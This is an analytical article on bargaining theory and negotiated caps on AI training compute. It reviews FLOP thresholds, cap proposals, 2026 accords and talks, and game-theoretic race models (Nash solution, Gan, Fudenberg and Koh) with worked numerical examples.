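# Bargaining solutions for negotiated limits on AI training compute

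## Compute caps and the bargaining problem

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that an AI developer may use to train a model. Developers, or the states behind them, might accept a cap because each fears what an unrestrained race could produce and would be more willing to hold back if its rivals did too. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, studies situations in which all parties could gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. It offers rules for choosing among those agreements.

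### Training compute, thresholds and caps

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

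The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the main reason for limiting compute rather than capabilities: developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late. They can estimate compute before a run begins, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. The institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, concedes that the measure is rough. Better data and algorithms produce more capability from the same FLOP, and compute used after the main training run also adds capability.

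Several laws already use FLOP thresholds to trigger duties for developers, but none sets a cap, which would forbid training runs above a given size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places transparency duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

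Proposed caps on training compute differ widely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which, all from 2025, include a numerical cap. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the strictest cap. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues (in *A Narrow Path*) and Anthony Aguirre (in *Keep the Future Human*) proposed higher ones.

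| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. The two proposals that set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP still differ in practice because they also limit the speed of computation. Miotti and colleagues set that limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster running at the lower speed limit would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with about 116 days at the higher one.

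A cap at the bottom of the range, 10²⁴ FLOP, would be lower than the compute used to train some existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposes this limit, puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. It estimates that a run at the limit costs around a million dollars. (Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would reach the limit in 730 days.) People could keep using older models that exceed the cap, but further training of them would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. The institute acknowledges that 10²⁴ is a gamble, since nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that holds, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the signing would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ at the signing,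 so a fixed cap would allow more capable models over time.

A different approach limits the share of a developer's computing power that goes into research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests as one option that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the first figure to 100% would amount to a pause. The paper also sketches two alternatives: allowing AI research only with the help of models that finished training about nine months earlier, or having outside assessors hold each company below a maximum level of risk.

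Under a share limit such as the 5% rule, a company with a million chips keeps 50,000 for capabilities research and a company with 200,000 keeps 10,000, so the leader's five-to-one advantage remains. A single FLOP cap would instead hold both to the same largest training run. The leader therefore has a reason to favour shares and the laggard has a reason to favour caps, even if they fully agree about the danger.

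### Where matters stood in December 2026

No agreement in force caps training compute, but demand for some way to slow AI development has grown. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In response, the AI Futures Project wrote proposals that would start with rules for American companies and extend them abroad later. The project acknowledges that the first step would gain little time, because China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone. An international agreement could provide years of extra time, perhaps decades.

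Some company heads have said similar things. In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of new models until safeguards catch up, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. He wanted the government to regulate all American frontier companies, with outside audits and evaluators permanently embedded in each. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed to embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right." Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would sign. Still, a company that would gladly slow down if others did, but was afraid to do so alone, would likely ask for rules that bind everyone.

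What the companies did sign, two weeks later, has nothing to do with pace. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
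- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

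None of the accord's four layers limits training compute, and the critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus, quickly noted that it doesn't mention pacing the frontier. The accord also has no legal weight. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that it describes only what companies "should" do. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements for the US committee on foreign investment adds that the firmer word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly, and that nothing changes their commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. The point about incentives matters more for a bargaining analysis, because if racing is as profitable after the accord as before it, the underlying problem remains.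 The signatories could in principle use their regular meetings to negotiate limits, but they have given the meetings the narrower purpose of setting safety standards and best practices.

Governments have made slightly more progress, though again on subjects other than compute limits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States had agreed, during President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, to open a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government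 had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

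Public accounts of these talks mention no cap on training compute, but Washington already limits China's compute without China's consent. On 16 November the Commerce Department again tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such export controls change how each side would fare without a deal, so they would affect the terms of a negotiated cap, though they are no substitute for one.

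### The bargaining problem

Suppose the two governments, or a handful of companies, negotiated caps. Game theorists would model them as n parties, here called developers, each of which is a company or a state acting for its companies. An agreement is a list of caps, one for each developer, perhaps with side payments of money, chips or technology that one party gives another for accepting a lower cap. Every agreement gives party i a payoff uᵢ, a number for how much that party values the outcome. If the outcome is risky, uᵢ is the expected payoff, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

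The feasible set S contains every combination of payoffs (u₁, …, uₙ) that an agreement could produce. Its frontier consists of the combinations at which no party can gain without another losing. The disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ) lists the parties' payoffs if the talks fail. Together, S and d make up the bargaining problem. The parties have something to bargain about only if S contains a combination that gives every party more than its dᵢ. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes any such pair (S, d) and selects one combination from S.

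The rule depends only on payoffs, so FLOP no longer appear in this description. Everything specific to AI has to enter through the way caps translate into payoffs.

A small worked model makes that translation concrete. Two developers choose amounts of training compute x₁ and x₂, in units such that a total of 1 would make disaster certain. If X is the total, disaster has probability X and leaves both developers with nothing. Otherwise developer i enjoys a benefit of √xᵢ, which grows with its own compute at a slowing rate. Its payoff is therefore (1 − X)√xᵢ. Without a deal each developer uses 0.25, the disaster risk is one half, and each payoff is 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25. Now put two deals on the table:

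| Deal | Cap on developer 1 | Cap on developer 2 | Payoff of developer 1 | Payoff of developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.284 | 0.259 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.259 | 0.284 |

Deals A and B each cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 33% and leave both developers better off than a race would. Developer 1 prefers A and developer 2 prefers B. Their shared interest in a cap doesn't determine which deal they choose, and if each holds out for its favourite, they may end up racing.

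Equal caps are an obvious compromise, but the developers must still agree on their level. Caps of 0.20 each give both developers a payoff of 0.268, which is more than they get by racing, but caps of one-sixth each give both 0.272, so the first pair lies inside the frontier. Equal caps also seem natural here only because the two developers are identical. If one has more chips, better algorithms, or less fear of disaster, it can object that equal caps reduce its payoff more than its rival's. "Equal" could then mean equal FLOP, equal percentage cuts, or equal gains in payoff.

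### Two ideas of Nash's, and two uses of a solution

Two separate concepts named after Nash are relevant to compute caps. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The race in the worked model is a Nash equilibrium. If developer 2 stays at 0.25, developer 1's payoff falls from 0.25 to about 0.246 if it moves up to 0.30, and to about the same level if it moves down to 0.20. This outcome persists without any agreement, so it is a natural disagreement point.

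The Nash bargaining solution selects the feasible agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which for two parties is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). For deal A the gains are 0.034 and 0.009, with a product of about 0.0003. Caps of one-sixth each give both developers a gain of 0.022 and a product of about 0.0005, the highest of any pair of caps in the model. But those caps are not an equilibrium of the original race. If developer 2 kept to one-sixth and developer 1 secretly went up to 0.28, developer 1's payoff would rise from 0.272 to 0.293. The solution assumes that the parties can bind themselves, so its usefulness depends on how well the caps can be verified.

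People also use bargaining solutions both to recommend agreements and to predict them. A mediator who wants a defensible proposal can write down some principles, for instance that identical parties should get identical treatment, and work out which agreement satisfies them. A theorist who wants a prediction usually specifies the procedure (who makes offers, how delay harms each side, what each side knows) and works out how self-interested negotiators would behave. In some of these models the parties arrive at or near Nash's solution, but theorists have to prove this for each procedure. A formula's apparent fairness is no assurance that Washington and Beijing would agree to what it recommends, and an accurate prediction of their agreement may describe a deal that simply rewards the side with less to lose.

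No published work appears to apply Nash's solution directly to caps on training compute, and little, if any, applies other bargaining rules to them. Existing proposals mostly concern which cap would be safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute defends its 10²⁴ cap on safety grounds and leaves further deliberation to treaty negotiators, while Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether inspectors could enforce a limit, setting aside commercial and sovereignty disputes. Economists and AI researchers have separately built models of AI races, which describe how developers behave without a deal. Combining those models with bargaining theory requires assumptions that neither literature supplies. The worked model combines them for illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real developer.

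## What each developer gains and risks from training compute

A developer's payoff from a given amount of training compute depends on the value of its models, the reward for being ahead of rivals, the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone, how much the developer values survival, and the cost of the compute.

### What goes into a payoff

More compute makes better models, but with diminishing returns. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) model how a single company's profit depends on its training compute. Model quality rises as a power of the number of parameters and training tokens, with an exponent of around 0.3. Each customer buys only if the quality meets a personal minimum, so a better model attracts more buyers and sells at a higher price. In the case most favourable to large models, where the price rises in step with quality, their formulas imply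 that revenue grows roughly as the 0.3 power of training compute, ignoring the cost of serving customers. Doubling the compute then adds about 23% to revenue.

With a less generous assumption about demand, Hao and Merrill find that companies spend more on training than would maximize profit. Their model assumes the company has a monopoly, so competition may explain the extra spending.

Developers fear falling behind if they slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, while the world would be no safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects coordinated pacing, in which all developers slow down together, to give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

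In race models, a disaster usually wipes out everyone's gains. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner's level is the probability of avoiding disaster, and a disaster sets every payoff to zero. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning and encourages the others to cut safety too. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

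A payoff of zero is a mild way to describe a catastrophe, since it makes extinction no worse than going out of business. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for something worse. They model two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI costs both states C, which may be larger than 1. If sᵢ is the probability that a win by state i is safe, its expected payoff against state j is:

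P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Racing sets s at 0.85 and pausing sets it at 1. For two equally capable states, with the winner getting everything (W = 1) and fairly little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the formulas imply that each state will pause alongside the other only if C is at least about 1.6. At that value, losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the winner's payoff, a C of about 0.8 is enough.

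Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much gloomier about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. If a race is already under way and a rival will deploy its system if you don't, waiting exposes you to the same disaster and also loses you the prize. The expected harm from the disaster is the same whether you deploy or wait, so even enormous harm deters nobody. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that, above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

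Tan and Roussel and colleagues disagree mainly about whether one party's restraint makes the world safer. It may not if the rival will deploy regardless. A cap that binds both parties does reduce the danger, so the size of the disaster matters when they negotiate the cap, even if that size had no effect on the race.

A cap would also save developers some of the cost of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computation for a frontier training run at about $500 million, and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. A cap would save less of the money developers have already committed to spend. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Developers could use chips bought for training to serve customers instead, but investors who paid to have a developer at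 the frontier may not consider that a fair exchange.

### The worked model and its frontier

The worked model keeps only the value of a developer's own models and the shared disaster. With X as the total compute, each developer's payoff is:

uᵢ = (1 − X)√xᵢ

Among textbook games, the worked model is closest to the tragedy of the commons, in which several users exploit a shared resource and each one's use spoils it for the rest. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) sets each user's payoff at xᵢ(1 − X). The worked model replaces the factor xᵢ with its square root because returns to compute diminish.

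To find the frontier, square the two payoffs and add them:

u₁² + u₂² = (1 − X)²(x₁ + x₂) = X(1 − X)²

The individual amounts x₁ and x₂ have dropped out, leaving only the total, so for any fixed total the possible payoff pairs lie on a quarter-circle around the origin. Dividing the compute differently moves the payoff pair along that quarter-circle, and changing the total changes the radius.

Both developers prefer a larger circle, so the next step is to find the total that makes X(1 − X)² as large as possible. Its derivative is (1 − X)(1 − 3X), which is zero at X = 1/3 and at X = 1. The second value means certain disaster and payoffs of zero. At X = 1/3 the expression equals 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/27, so the frontier is the arc

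u₁² + u₂² = 4/27

with both payoffs at zero or above. Its radius is about 0.385. (The race, with payoffs of 0.25 each, lies on a circle of radius 0.354.) If a deal puts the developers inside the arc, they can both gain by keeping the same proportions and moving the total to one-third. Smaller totals reach every point inside, so the feasible set is the whole quarter-disc. It is a convex set: a straight line between any two of its points never leaves it.

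| Cap on developer 1 | Cap on developer 2 | Payoff of developer 1 | Payoff of developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0 | 0.385 | 0 |
| 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.192 |
| 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.192 | 0.333 |

Every row has the same one-in-three risk of disaster. Developer 2 gives up more for each gain by developer 1 as the deal tilts further in developer 1's favor. Near the equal split, developer 2 gives up about 0.01 for every 0.01 that developer 1 gains. At caps of 0.250 and 0.083, it gives up about 0.017 for the same gain.

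The best equal caps are one-sixth each because, at that level, a little more compute benefits the developer using it at a rate of 0.816 per unit, while the added risk harms each of the two developers at a rate of 0.408 per unit. The two losses together equal the gain, so moving the caps would bring no further net gain. But the developer using the extra compute bears only one of those losses, so it would gain by exceeding its cap.

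The frontier total depends on the assumption that benefit grows as the square root of compute. If benefit instead grows as compute to the power a, the same derivation puts the frontier at X = a/(1 + a). With an exponent of 0.3, roughly what Hao and Merrill's formulas give for revenue, the total is 0.23 instead of 0.33. With no diminishing returns (a = 1), it is 0.5 and the arc becomes a straight line.

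The one-third risk comes from treating a disaster as no worse than having no models, so it isn't a guide to how much risk is acceptable. If each developer also puts a value of 1 on avoiding disaster, its payoff becomes (1 − X)(√xᵢ + 1). The best equal caps then fall from 0.167 to about 0.038 each, and the risk falls from 33% to 7.5%. Caps of 0.167 would now give each developer a payoff of 0.94, less than the 1 it would get if neither trained anything.

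The most serious omission is the reward for leading. With a prize worth 1, which each developer wins with a probability equal to its share of the total compute, the payoff becomes (1 − X)(√xᵢ + xᵢ/X). The developers still race to 0.25 each, because the prize gives them more to win but also more to lose in a disaster, and here the two effects cancel. But the best equal caps drop to 0.075 each, with a 15% risk of disaster. Under equal caps each developer has an even chance of the prize at any level of compute, so the caps can raise the prize's expected value only by reducing the risk of disaster. The prize therefore widens the gap between the compute developers use when racing and the caps they would agree to. A contest that favoured the leader more sharply would also make them use more compute when racing.

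### Gan's model of three developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds the prize into a much more detailed model. Three identical developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each developer chooses a constant share of its compute for capabilities research. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Developer i's payoff is:

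Uᵢ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTᵢ) × (Πpᵢ + B)

The factor e^(−H) is the probability that nobody causes a catastrophe. H is the cumulative hazard, to which each developer's research contributes. Tᵢ is the number of months developer i takes to reach the end of the period, and r is its discount rate, 0.25% a month. Every developer that survives has a business worth B. The winner also gets a prize Π, worth three times B, and pᵢ is developer i's chance of winning the contest. A developer one year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

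Going slower reduces risk because safety research continues in the meantime. By Gan's numbers, one more year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slower also adds risk, because developers spend more months operating dangerous systems. If they learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only add risk, so racing developers wouldn't slow down and a common rule wouldn't require them to.

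How much safety would a developer have to gain before it accepted one more month of delay? If a common rule moved all three together, a reduction of 0.0025 in the cumulative hazard would do, or 0.25% a month in Gan's notation. That just makes up for getting the payoffs a month later. A racing developer holds out for 8.3% a month, which has three parts:

- 0.25% for the later payoff, as under a common rule
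- 0.50% because it ignores the losses that its own research threatens to impose on the other two
- 7.5% because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize

The last part disappears under a common rule, since somebody wins the prize at any speed. The outcomes are very far apart:

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
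|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule cuts the research share by a factor of about 800 but makes the takeoff period less than four times as long. This is because Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so a slow developer reaches the later stages with far more of it, and that research has diminishing returns. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months. A limit on shares therefore has to be very strict to gain much time. If all three developers spent 5% on capabilities research, the most that one of the AI Futures Project's options would allow, the probability of catastrophe in the model would still be 40%. (That option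 also raises safety research to 25% of compute, which should lower the figure.)

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of the three adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals slow only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. More safety research without a limit on speed is also disappointing. When Gan raises every developer's safety share to 25%, they respond by putting all their remaining compute into capabilities research, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. In the model, the White House accord could lower the risk only through this kind of safety work.

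Awarding the prize by lottery, which removes the contest, closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each developer first had to count all the harm its own research threatens, removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because a developer that bears a third of the harm reacts three times as strongly to any private reward for speed as one that bears all of it, so the two effects multiply. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

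### How much of this is assumption

All the figures in the table's row for the race are assumptions built into the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project, along with a 40% risk under strict regulation that helps determine how much safety research achieves. The AI Futures Project had offered those figures only "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capabilities research, and adjusted the model's contest to produce that share. The paper describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, so they show how far a race and a common rule would diverge if the scenario were right, but not how dangerous the actual race is.

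Gan also refits the model to a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% risk from racing | 25% risk from racing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain a racing developer demands for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Same, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

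A common rule still slows development drastically, but it now reduces risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest no longer explains most of the gap on average. The approach fails below a racing risk of about 11.8%, because impatience and the neglect of harm to others would already push developers past the 50% share, so no contest can make them stop there. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, which is below that threshold. The survey questions aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, for which a higher figure would be reasonable, but anyone who believes the lower numbers can't use this version of the model to explain the race.

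Some of the model's simplifications also matter for negotiations. Developers in the model can't change their research share as they learn more, and their payoffs leave out revenue from customers, which in reality would offset some of their losses under a cap. The model also limits shares of compute, while a FLOP cap would stay fixed as total compute grew.

### When the choice of bargaining rule matters

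If the three developers in Gan's model negotiated a common research share, they would all arrive at the same time, and each would have a one-in-three chance of the prize. Their payoffs would be equal at any share, so all three would prefer the same one, 0.06%. Any bargaining rule that rejects an outcome when another would make everyone better off would select it.

If the caps can differ, a rule also has to treat identical parties alike. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, lists efficiency and symmetry among the classic and mostly undisputed requirements of bargaining theory. In the worked model, these two properties alone lead to caps of one-sixth each, which Nash's solution selects. Its best-known competitor, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. It also satisfies both properties, so it selects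 the same caps. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) makes the same point about a straight-line frontier, on which both solutions give each party half.

Real developers differ, so they can disagree even about the level of a single common cap. Suppose that in the worked model developer 1 keeps the original payoff, while developer 2 has the same payoff plus a value of 1 on avoiding disaster. Developer 1 then prefers a common cap of 0.167, and developer 2 prefers 0.038. Between those levels, any change in the cap that helps one developer hurts the other.

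Without a deal, developer 1 would use 0.3125 and the more cautious developer 2 would use 0.0625, giving developer 1 a payoff of 0.349. Developer 1 would refuse every common cap, because the most it could get from one is 0.272. Unequal caps of 0.27 and 0.04 would make both better off than racing, but they would give nearly seven times as much compute to the developer that cares less about disaster. Developer 2 might well call that unfair, and efficiency and symmetry can't settle the dispute because the developers are no longer alike.

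Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can then give quite different answers. To compare them, Steinerberger scales each two-party problem so that both parties get 0 without a deal and could get at most 1 with one. The two solutions differ most on a frontier that strongly favours party 2. There, Nash's solution gives party 1 a payoff of 0.5 and party 2 the full 1, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both two-thirds. Switching from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky would cut party 2's payoff by a third and raise party 1's by a third.

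## What happens if no agreement is reached

Nash's solution measures each party's gain from its disagreement payoff, so a developer that would do well without a deal gets more from a deal. In the worked model, identical developers each get a cap of one-sixth. If developer 2 has chips for only 0.10 units of compute, the caps become about 0.248 for developer 1 and about 0.086 for developer 2. The danger and benefits of compute stay the same, so the caps change only because the disagreement payoffs do. Each developer therefore has a reason to raise its own disagreement payoff and lower its rival's.

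The disagreement point depends on what the parties would do if the talks collapsed. If they would race, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium of the race. But the race may have several equilibria, and a party may be able to commit in advance to something more harmful than racing.

### The race in the worked model

In the race, each developer chooses its own compute and takes its rival's as given. Developer 1 maximizes (1 − x₁ − x₂)√x₁. At its best choice, the benefit of slightly more compute equals the cost of the added risk:

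(1 − x₁ − x₂) / (2√x₁) = √x₁

Multiplying both sides by 2√x₁ gives 1 − x₁ − x₂ = 2x₁, or x₁ = (1 − x₂)/3. Developer 2's best choice is likewise x₂ = (1 − x₁)/3. Both equations hold only when x₁ = x₂ = 0.25, the race outcome given earlier.

For every unit of compute that developer 2 gives up, developer 1 adds a third of a unit. Suppose developer 2 has chips for only 0.10. Developer 1 then uses (1 − 0.10)/3 = 0.30. Developer 2's best response would be 0.233, which exceeds its capacity, so it uses all its chips. The risk falls from 50% to 40%, and the payoffs are 0.6 × √0.30 = 0.329 for developer 1 and 0.6 × √0.10 = 0.190 for developer 2.

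The model has other equilibria if both developers have very large stocks of chips. In one, each developer trains 1 unit, disaster is certain, and both get zero. Neither can gain by training less, because the other's 1 unit is enough to make disaster certain. This equilibrium is fragile, because even a slight chance that the rival will train less than 1 unit makes restraint worthwhile. But it is still a Nash equilibrium, and it would put the disagreement point at (0, 0) instead of (0.25, 0.25).

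### When racing and pacing are both equilibria

A more serious case of multiple equilibria comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the hazard never falls as that firm moves further above it. Until disaster strikes, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

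Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which an endless race from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. They then compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader may slow down to let it catch up, and firms level at the threshold advance together at speed g.

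| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; firms level at the threshold can't keep pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The cutoffs reflect what a firm loses by slowing down. If both firms slow from speed 1 to speed g, each firm's profit growth falls by only (1 − g)(α − β), because each benefits from its rival's slower progress. If the leader slows alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. In the middle region, the danger is great enough to justify slowing down together but too small to justify slowing down alone. This region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more harm to a firm's profits.

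In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. By its formulas, two firms that are level at the threshold each get a payoff of 0.400 per unit of current profit if they both pace and 0.345 if they both race. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. A leader gets 0.345 if it races from the start, but 0.340 if it lets a rival that will race regardless catch up and then races too.

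The gain from an agreement is hard to model because it depends on what the firms expect to happen without one. An agreement to pace raises each firm's payoff by 16% if they expect to race otherwise, but adds nothing if they expect to pace anyway. The equilibrium analysis gives no reason to choose one expectation over the other, and the two firms might not share the same one.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain, but hidden progress favours racing. If the model is changed so that rivals see a new system only after a fixed lag L, a firm can secretly build a lead of (1 − g)L before they respond. Pacing is then an equilibrium only up to some maximum lag, provided the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff. By shortening this lag, evaluators embedded in the companies, which Amodei and Altman have endorsed, could change what happens without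 a deal as well as help to enforce one.

If capabilities start far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the strategies that support pacing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The race is therefore a more plausible disagreement point if safety research is already far behind.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, which makes it the obvious disagreement point. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that AI fits this description. It revises the usual payoffs to reflect the dangers of racing and the difficulty of turning a lead into lasting dominance. The table compares both versions with the worked model when each developer has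 only two options, training 0.25 (racing) or one-sixth (holding back).

| A party's own payoff | Neither races | Only it races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view of the race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Worked model | 0.272 | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.250 |

With the revised payoffs, a party gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, in addition to mutual racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a lead might be worth little. Companies can't reliably stop a capable state from stealing their models, laggards can learn from the leader's systems, and a rival that fears domination may resort to sabotage. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, might also leave no human in control of the result.

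These reasons are plausible, but the table supports a weaker conclusion than the authors draw. In the revised version, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a party with any doubt about its rival would race. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back only if a lone racer gets less than 3, and the authors ask readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

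Writing in mid-2025, they also argued that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of talent between companies and countries. By September 2026 the heads of leading American companies were calling for a slower pace, which makes that argument harder to sustain, at least as it applies to the companies.

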